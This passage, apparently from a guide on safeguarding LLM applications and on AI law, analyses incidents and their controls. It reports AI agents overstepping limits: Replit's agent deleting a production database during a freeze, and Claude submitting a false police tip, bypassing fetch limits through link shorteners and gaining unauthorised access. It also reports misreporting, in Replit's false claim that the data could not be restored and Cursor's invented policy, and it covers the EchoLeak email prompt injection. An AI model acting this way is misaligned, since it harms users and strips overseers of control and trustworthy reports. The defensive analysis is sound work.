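OpenAI also sometimes runs its reasoning model alongside the conversation and intervenes afterwards. The airline could do this for replies that might contain medical advice and have staff contact the passenger if the judge finds a problem. For an email containing personal data, the judge's finding would come too late, as with the passport numbers sent to the hotel.

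## Four production failures and what each control could have done

When a company blocks whatever either of two gates flags, the benefit depends on how much their errors overlap, as the previous section noted. If each gate misses 10% of violations, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but that is correct only if the errors are independent. In general,

joint miss rate = first gate's miss rate × second gate's miss rate on the violations the first gate missed

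The second factor can be very different from the second gate's overall miss rate. Out of 1,000 violations, the first gate misses 100, and the result depends on what the second gate does with those 100:

| Relationship between the errors | Missed by both gates | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The gates never miss the same violation | 0 | 0% |
| The errors are independent | 10 | 1% |
| Half of each gate's misses are shared | 50 | 5% |
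| The gates always miss the same violations | 100 | 10% |

Two measured miss rates of 10% are consistent with every row. To find out which row applies, the company has to run both gates on the same known violations and count how many get past both. Even if none out of 100 did, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

Two gates with independent errors produce nearly as many false blocks as possible for their individual error rates. If each wrongly stops 1% of acceptable requests, together they stop 1.99%, or nearly 2,000 a day out of 100,000, compared with 1,000 for one gate. Using gates that have less in common tends to reduce the number of violations both miss, but it also tends to increase the total number of acceptable requests blocked.

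A database lookup and a text classifier have less in common than two classifiers that read the same text. But a second control helps only if it can detect the failure. A malware filter and a gate on refunds miss every false statement about baggage fees, even when used together.

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much a control depends on the information it has. Two are not strictly production failures. Researchers found the flaw in Microsoft's assistant before any known attack, and the false police tip came from a task that Anthropic ran internally. Nobody appears to have rerun the incidents with other controls, so what follows about preventing them is inference from the published accounts.

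### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, the AI code editor Cursor was logging users out when they switched between devices. Fortune reports that customers who contacted support received an email from "Sam", which said the logouts were expected behaviour under a new login policy. Sam was an AI bot, and there was no such policy. The email, as eWeek quotes it, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

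Users discovered the error by comparing notes on Reddit and the forum Hacker News. Some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." In the post, reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he blamed "a front-line AI support bot". Truell later explained that a change meant to make sessions more secure had logged some users out by mistake. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), Cursor refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails. It continued to use AI for first replies.

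A test before release could have shown that the bot tended to invent policies, but only if it included questions that Cursor's documentation did not answer. The bot should have answered these by saying that it didn't know and would pass the question to a person. The grader would have needed a complete list of Cursor's real policies. Cursor was unlikely to have written a test about these particular logouts, because they were an unintended effect of a software change. Once the complaints began, replaying recent support messages could have revealed the problem if someone had checked the answers.

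Provider moderation would almost certainly have let the email through. A limit of one device per subscription is an ordinary policy for a software company, and the provider had no reason to know that Cursor had no such limit.

A classifier gate had a better chance of stopping the email, because a grounding check could have compared the reply with Cursor's terms and scored it low for lack of support. Cursor would have had to supply the terms, keep them up to date and accept some false alarms. The check would also have had to stop the email if evidence was merely missing, since the terms might not have mentioned devices.

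No exact rule can decide whether a freely written sentence about company policy is true. A rule could have limited the bot to approved answers, or sent every question about account access to staff. Either would have prevented this email, but the bot would have been less flexible and people would have had more work. A rule can also guarantee that every AI-written email carries a label, which is the change Cursor made. The label gives customers a reason to doubt a strange answer but doesn't make the answer correct.

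### Replit's deleted database

Three months later, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with the coding agent from Replit, a platform for developing and running software. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts, then told it to freeze the code. When he returned, the agent had erased the database.

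Lemkin discovered the deletion himself and published screenshots on July 18, 2025. He had also given the agent a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). That explanation is model-generated text and is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

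The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The lasting harm was therefore small, but a customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. Over the following weekend, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so that an agent working on new code would no longer have access to live data. Fortune (2025) lists two further changes, a better rollback system and a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes without risking the live application.

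A rule-based gate could have done more than the other controls, by rejecting every command that changed production data during a freeze. It would have needed two facts, whether the target was the production database and whether a freeze was in force. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation, so a gate could have enforced it only if Replit had also recorded it as a setting outside the model's control.

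For a coding agent, the database is the best place to enforce that rule. The agent can send a delete command by many routes, but none will work if its credentials don't permit changes to production data. Masad wrote that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". That claim is reasonable if the agent has no other credentials, though it doesn't cover data in the development database or faulty code that a developer later releases.

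Requiring human approval would have helped too. Lemkin had asked to see every change first, but compliance depended entirely on the model. Software that paused each destructive command until Lemkin approved it would have enforced that request.

A classifier gate could have compared the proposed command with the conversation and detected that it contradicted the freeze. It would have needed the instruction, the command and enough context to tell that the command would delete data. It might have missed a deletion inside a longer script. A grounding check could have compared the false claim about recovery with Replit's documentation. The rollback feature covers database changes, according to a description quoted in The Stack.

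Before release, Replit could have tested the agent on copies of real projects, with a freeze in force and an unfinished task that a database change would complete. Grading would only have required comparing the database before and after the test. But Lemkin's agent deleted the data after nine days of work, and a short test might never build up a similar history.

The model's provider had little evidence that the deletion was harmful, because developers delete databases for good reasons every day and a misuse filter can't distinguish a live database from a test copy unless the conversation makes clear which it is. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring, which came later, might have flagged the deletion, though possibly too late to stop it.

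### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security made public in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and if Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an ordinary question, it could disclose internal information to the sender. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim's researchers reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used it against a customer.

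Aim reported that its email got past a classifier Microsoft already had for detecting injected instructions. That classifier could still have had a low miss rate for ordinary attacks. A second classifier might have caught the email, or might have missed it for the same reason.

A rule-based gate could have controlled where the data went, regardless of the wording. For example, once text from outside the company had entered Copilot's context, the gate could have blocked any output that sent information to an unapproved address. It would have needed a reliable label for the source of every piece of text and a complete list of the ways a reply can cause a network request. The list is harder to produce. Microsoft had already restricted how Copilot's replies could contact outside servers, but Aim's attack used a gap in those restrictions.

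A stricter rule would forbid putting outside email and confidential files in the same context. That would prevent this kind of leak, but it would also block much of what people use Copilot for. For example, Copilot needs both to compare a supplier's emailed offer with an internal budget. One way to allow some of these tasks is to track where each value came from, as CaMeL does.

A test with a planted secret might have found the flaw before release. The tester puts a made-up password in an internal file, emails the company from an outside account, asks Copilot ordinary questions and searches all outgoing traffic for the password. The grader can detect a leak without identifying the attack, but it has to recognise the password in encoded form. The test emails also have to contain an attack that works. If they had contained only well-known injections, the classifier would probably have caught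 them, and the test could easily have missed the flaw.

Ordinary misuse filters were unlikely to react, because neither a budget nor a customer list is harmful content. Microsoft ran the application, so companies using Copilot could not insert a gate between the model's output and the employee's screen. They could only limit what Copilot could access, for example by tightening permissions on their files.

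### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. The model filled in and submitted the page's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

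The police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The website had never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. The department replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and called on technology companies to stop their systems from submitting false information.

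Two days later, Anthropic described this kind of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), without naming the organisations concerned. It judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". The company is changing its training to make such actions less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

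Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation fits the Philadelphia case less well. The assignment was to perform tasks on whatever page came up, and when the page is a form, filling it in is an obvious task. The set-up of the exercise may have been as much at fault as the model.

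The simplest rule-based gate would have blocked every form submission to a site outside an approved list. It needed only the request type and destination, not any information about murders. Such a gate has to check the request's final destination. Anthropic's report also covers cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool, and a gate that read only the shortened address would have checked the wrong site. Some sites also accept data through ordinary page addresses, without a form submission. Removing live web access, as Anthropic did, blocks all of these routes, but evaluations then have to rely on copies of websites.

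If a task requires the live web, a classifier gate could check whether a form has serious consequences, as a police tip, a benefits claim or a medical referral does and a search box does not. The classifier would have needed the page as well as the submitted text, because the sentence "I may have information" is harmless on most websites. Telling the classifier that the task was made up would also have helped, since no invented task can justify a statement to the police.

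Provider moderation is an odd category here because Anthropic was both the provider and the one running the model. Its misuse classifiers target things such as malware and dangerous biology, and a short message offering information to the police resembles neither. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a newer classifier that acts before a tool call runs. If it detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Even if it had been running in July, it might not have flagged the Philadelphia form, because the model was supposed to be using websites.

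An evaluation on saved copies of web pages could have exposed the behaviour without involving the police. The tester would have needed some pages where submitting a form is plainly wrong, and a record of what the model tried to submit.

### How long a failure can stay hidden

Cursor's customers and Lemkin noticed the problem themselves because it affected them directly. A false tip in a spam folder has no effect that anyone would notice, so someone has to look for it in the records.

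Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found these transcripts in August only because it was gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

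Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It didn't rule out less severe incidents, and Anthropic considers the actions in its October report, which include submitting sensitive forms, significantly less severe. The result also depends on both stages, because Claude didn't review transcripts that the first scan failed to flag.

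A smaller company can't search on this scale, but it also has far fewer records. Logging each tool call with its destination and effect makes most of the work easier. A list of every website where a model had submitted a form would have been much shorter than the transcripts, and a police website would have stood out.

### Which control suits which failure

The table applies the same reasoning to the five kinds of failure introduced at the start. The entries are judgements about what each control can do when a company has set it up well.

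| Kind of failure | Test before release | Provider moderation | Rule-based gate | Classifier gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement to a customer (Cursor, and Replit's claim about recovery) | Can estimate how often it happens if the test includes questions with no documented answer | Unlikely to help, because the provider doesn't know the company's policies | Can require labels or approved text, but can't judge free text | Can compare a reply with approved sources, with some errors |
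| Action against policy or instructions (Replit, Philadelphia) | Can find frequent failures safely on a copy of the system | May notice, possibly after the action | Can prevent it if the rule is exact and covers every route | Can flag an action that doesn't fit the request |
| Data leak (EchoLeak) | Can detect leaks of planted secrets, for attacks the testers think of | Can catch some injected instructions | Can stop labelled data from reaching unapproved destinations | Can recognise some private data and some attacks |
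| Misuse by a user | Can measure responses to known harmful requests | Often the strongest control, because it covers many customers | Can limit access, amounts and number of attempts | Can apply the company's own policy to requests and replies |
| Legitimate request wrongly blocked | Can measure it with acceptable requests | Can cause it | Can cause it if the rule or the data is wrong | Can cause it, at a rate that depends on the threshold |

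In the second row, a gate on the database would have stopped Replit's deletion but not the Philadelphia form, and a list of approved websites would have done the reverse. A company therefore has to choose a control for each action its own agent can take, starting with the irreversible ones.

### From an incident to a test case and a rule

An incident gives a company a real example of a failure, which it didn't have before release. To use it as a test, the company has to save the conversation, the exact application version and the state of the database, and write down what should have happened. In the Replit case, the production database should have stayed unchanged. In the Cursor case, the bot should have said that it had no explanation for the logouts.

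One run of the new test is rarely enough. Suppose the old version fails in 4% of attempts. If a developer changes the prompt and sees ten clean runs, the change may have achieved nothing, because the old version would do the same about 66% of the time. It would produce 100 clean runs only about 2% of the time, so that result is fairly good evidence of an improvement.

The company should also write variations, or it may fix only a single example. For the police form, similar tests could use a benefits claim, a job application and a complaint to a regulator. Some of the new cases should be legitimate requests that look like the incident, such as a developer asking to delete an old test database. Without them, an agent or gate that refused everything would pass.

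After that, the company can ask whether it could state the failure as an exact rule, using only facts that its software records:

| Incident | Possible rule | Is it exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A development agent cannot change production data | Yes |
| Philadelphia | A model in an evaluation cannot send data to a live website | Yes |
| EchoLeak | A reply based on outside email cannot contact an unapproved address | Yes, if every text carries a correct label of origin |
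| Cursor | The bot cannot describe a policy that doesn't exist | No, so it needs a classifier, approved answers or a person |

An exact rule can still be wrong, so before enforcing it, the company can run it over past records, or in observe mode for a week, to see what it would have blocked. Replit's rule would also stop an agent from making database changes that a new version of the application needs, so developers would need a separate, approved way to make them. Otherwise, they would soon ask for the agent's old access back.

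## What the law requires of providers and deployers

Cursor began labelling its AI-written support emails after customers complained. Since August 2026, European Union law has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Some laws require a test before release, a control that acts during use, continuing monitoring, or a record. Others require only an outcome, such as not misleading customers, and let the company decide how to achieve it.

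### Provider and deployer in EU law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider, in the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page, is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

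These definitions produce three roles for an application built on a language model:

- The *model provider*, such as Anthropic, supplies the general-purpose model.
- The *system provider* builds the application around it. The Act calls a system provider that integrates a model a "downstream provider", even if the model is its own, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sets out in its list of terms.
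- The *deployer* uses the finished system in its work.

An airline that builds a customer-service agent on a rented model and runs it on its own website is both the system's provider and its deployer. It is a provider even if it never sells the agent, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, according to the definitions published by Digital Policy Alert. If the airline bought a finished assistant and ran it under the vendor's name, it would normally be only the deployer. The law also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often much more complex than these roles suggest.

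Under the Act, model providers must give system providers technical documentation about the model. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, and track, document and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model in general, so they don't require a company such as Anthropic to find out whether an airline's agent applies the refund rules correctly.

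### How a customer becomes a provider

The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some police work. The second covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that handles flight cancellations is very unlikely to belong to either group, but a system that ranks applicants for cabin crew jobs is high-risk.

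The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider must also design the system to record events automatically and to let people oversee it while it runs, and must monitor it after release.

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which another company, including a deployer, can take over these duties:

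1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. (A contract can allocate the duties differently.)
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the airline has a licence for a general office assistant, and someone in its personnel department writes a prompt that scores job applications. The assistant was not high-risk when the airline bought it, but scoring applications is a high-risk use, so the airline may now be the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. If so, it would have to test and document the system itself, even though it changed no code.

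The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but the amended article still requires it to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These requirements don't apply if the original provider clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the personnel department could have to meet all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to do so.

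Article 25 also requires a high-risk system's provider and the companies that supply its parts to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, explicitly includes AI models among those parts and adds fines for breaking these cooperation rules. Free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

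### What Article 26 asks of a deployer

If the airline buys its applicant-ranking system from a software company, keeps the vendor's name on it and uses it as intended, the airline is only a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists a deployer's duties, and the table groups the main duties by what they require.

| Duty | What it could mean for the airline | What the law demands |
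|---|---|---|
| Take measures to ensure use follows the provider's instructions | If the instructions limit the system to cabin crew, recruiters don't use it for pilots | An outcome, which software restrictions can help achieve |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | A trained recruiter can overrule a ranking | A runtime control, performed by people |
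| Ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, where the deployer controls it | The system receives complete applications and the right job description | An outcome |
| Monitor the system as the instructions describe | Staff check whether the rankings start to go wrong | Monitoring |
| Suspend use and report if the system may present a risk | The airline turns the ranking off and ranks applicants by hand | A runtime control and a report |
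| Keep automatically generated logs for at least six months | The airline can later find out how the system ranked a rejected applicant | A record |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them | Applicants receive a notice | An outcome |

Employers also have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Public authorities have further registration duties.

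The human oversight duty is less specific than the approval step described in the first section, because the article doesn't require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Having a recruiter review rankings at the end of the day might be enough in some cases and too late in others. The provider's instructions should describe the oversight measures, and the deployer can decide how to organise its staff to carry them out. But assigning one person to check 2,000 rankings a day would hardly meet the requirement for "necessary support".

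The airline has two separate reporting duties. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If it identifies a *serious incident*, which includes death, serious harm to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules that normally apply to providers.

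The six-month minimum applies to logs "under their control". A vendor that hosts the whole system may hold logs that the airline never receives, although the vendor has its own duty to keep them. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

The Act places the testing duty on the provider. Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to run its own offline evaluation or install a gate. That makes sense for a finished product with fixed instructions, but less sense for a language model application, because the deployer often supplies the documents the system reads. As the earlier sections showed, a test on one set of inputs is weak evidence of how the system will fail on another.

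### Duties in force and duties still to come

None of the duties in Articles 25 and 26 apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union now has this timetable:

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans on harmful practices; the duty to support staff in learning about AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
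| 2 August 2026 | The transparency duties of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for systems that were already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety laws |

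The 2026 regulation also softened the staff training duty. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

A further exemption covers high-risk systems put on the market before December 2027. The high-risk duties apply to such a system, for example a recruitment system, only if its design changes significantly after that date. Later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

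This exemption may not last long for software built on a language model. Providers retire old models, and replacing the model can alter how the system treats every applicant. A regulator could well call that a significant change. An airline that wanted to stay exempt would therefore have a reason to keep using an outdated model.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most applications, such as ChatGPT, whose provider belongs to the same group as the model's provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed text of the regulation, leaves other deployers to national authorities. If the airline's agent caused harm, a national authority would examine the airline, and the AI Office would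 handle any investigation of the underlying model.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 applies to many systems that aren't high-risk, including the airline's customer-service agent. It divides duties between system providers and deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty covers systems built for a two-way exchange with people, but not those working in the background. A support bot that signs its emails "Sam" and answers customers directly would probably need a notice.

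This duty requires an outcome, and a simple runtime control can achieve it. If the airline's software starts every conversation with a fixed line saying that the assistant is an AI, passengers will see it whatever the model writes. Instructing the model to say so in the system prompt would work most of the time, which isn't enough because the duty applies to every conversation.

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect where it came from. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Exceptions include computer code, short sequences of letters or numbers, and standard editing tools.

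The deployer must disclose different things. If the airline used a telephone system that inferred callers' emotions from their voices, it would have to tell callers that the system did this. If it published a *deepfake*, such as a realistic AI-made video of its chief executive, it would have to label the video. The software provider's hidden mark doesn't satisfy this duty, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools.

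AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless someone has reviewed its substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Correcting spelling doesn't count as review. A company relying on this exception would be wise to record who checked the text and what they changed.

Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply with the marking and labelling rules. Companies that don't sign it must show compliance by other means and may receive more questions from regulators.

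### The ban on intimate images without consent

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans certain AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers agreed on the change after worldwide outrage over images made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported.

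The ban treats providers and deployers very differently. A provider breaks it by marketing a system or putting it into service in either of two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

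A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the material. The European Union's explanatory text adds that the ban doesn't cover accidental generation by a deployer, or lawful use of a system that lacks the safeguards its provider should have added.

If an airline uses a rented image model to offer a feature that places passengers' photos in holiday scenes, the airline is the system provider. It could therefore break the ban if users can easily make the feature undress people and the airline has no adequate safeguards. A travel agency that used the feature for advertisements and once got a revealing image by accident would not have broken the ban. A private individual who deliberately misused the feature at home would not have broken it either, because the Act does not cover personal use, though criminal law may well apply.

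The ban comes closer than most of the Act to requiring runtime enforcement. The explanatory text lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, "runtime prompt guardrails", content filters, limits on use and detection of abuse, but doesn't make any particular one compulsory. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways. The provider must also respond when it learns that people have bypassed them.

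The law thus covers how well a filter works as well as whether one exists, and a provider will need tests to show that its filter works. It is unclear how low the failure rate must be. The article refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the explanatory text accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood, and neither gives a number. A test with no failures in 1,000 attempts would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which could mean thousands of images on a popular service. A regulator may therefore pay as much attention to how quickly the provider fixed known bypasses as to its test scores.

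Testing these safeguards is also legally difficult, because a successful attack produces the prohibited material. For child sexual abuse material, legitimate red teaming and evaluation may be a defence where national law allows it, according to the explanatory text. For images of adults, testers can use pictures of consenting people or of people who don't exist.

The ban doesn't cover cartoonish images, or edits to an existing intimate image that don't make it more revealing, such as changing the background. Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, the highest fine under the Act.

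### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can be liable for its chatbot's statements even where no law was written for AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable under ordinary negligence law for a mistaken answer from its chatbot.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the answer linked to a page stating that the reduction was not available after travel. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer, bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

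For a claim of *negligent misrepresentation*, Moffatt had to show five things:

1. Air Canada owed him a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. He reasonably relied on it.
5. His reliance caused him a loss.

On the negligence claim in Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was a customer. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this argument remarkable because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the company was responsible for everything on the site, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

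Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the company's website against another, or know which part to believe. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88, roughly the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot predates most companies' use of large language models for customer service. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so another tribunal could easily apply it to a modern agent that tells a passenger a basic economy ticket is refundable.

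Moffatt's claim concerned an outcome, a misleading statement that cost him money, but the standard was reasonable care. The tribunal didn't hold that a company must pay for every error its chatbot makes. An airline that had tested its agent on fare questions, checked answers against the policy and corrected known mistakes would have had a better argument than Air Canada. It might still have lost, because a court could find that reasonable care also means honouring a clear promise on which a customer relied. (Contract and consumer law may also give customers other grounds for a claim.)

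### Colorado and California

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. The law has been contested ever since, so the 2024 version is a guide to its approach, but companies should check the current statute for specific duties and dates.

The 2024 version covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and insurance. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Deployers had to adopt a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and after substantial modifications, and keep records. A person who received an unfavourable decision had a right to the reasons for it, a chance to correct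 wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human.

Colorado's approach therefore required more of deployers than Article 26 does in one respect, because they had to assess the system themselves. The impact assessment was a recorded analysis and didn't require the system to pass a performance test. Most of these duties probably wouldn't have applied to the airline's refund agent, though the law also required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI.

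California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Chatbots used only for customer service are exempt, so the law doesn't affect an ordinary airline assistant. It applies to the operator that makes the chatbot available, whether or not that operator trained the model.

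SB 243 sets unusually direct rules for conversations with companion chatbots. Operators may run these chatbots only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also publish details of the protocol and tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

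Operators have extra duties when they know that a user is a minor. By default, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

The three-hour reminder needs only a clock and the user's recorded age, so a rule-based gate can handle it. Recognising suicidal thoughts needs a classifier, and the law doesn't set a permitted miss rate. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but that count leaves out users whose suicidal thoughts the system missed. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

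### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

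A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The supplier of a defective component, which could be a language model, may also be liable. A company that only uses someone else's system is normally not liable under the directive, but a company that substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer.

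Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and it excludes data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses it privately. Replit's agent deleted a database of business contacts, so that loss would probably not qualify, but a manufacturer could be liable if its home assistant erased someone's family photographs. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's overpriced ticket.

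A manufacturer that still controls its software can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if an update, or the lack of a security update, caused the defect. If an application's model and prompts keep changing, testing before the first release therefore addresses only part of the manufacturer's potential liability.

The directive requires an outcome, a product that is safe enough, but tests and logs can be decisive evidence in a case. Once the injured person has made a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption.

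## Whether provider safeguards can meet a deployer's duties

A company that has to show a court or regulator that its application was reasonably safe needs test results, logs and a record of who reviewed what. If an airline rents its model from a provider, the provider's classifiers and monitoring supply some of this evidence, but the contract leaves the airline responsible for nearly everything its agent says and does.

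### Who answers for the output

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether an output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise accurate outputs. The customer must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently.

That notice may not protect the airline much, since Air Canada lost its case even though its chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. The airline's contract requires it to display the notice, but a court could still make it pay a refund that its agent promised.

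The terms also contain *indemnities*, which are promises to defend another company against a claim and pay what a court awards. Anthropic indemnifies paying customers against claims that their authorised use of Claude, or its outputs, violates someone's intellectual property rights. Exceptions include claims arising from the customer's own inputs or from combining Claude with other companies' technology. The indemnity does not cover claims over a wrong refund promise, a leaked passport number or an unfair hiring decision.

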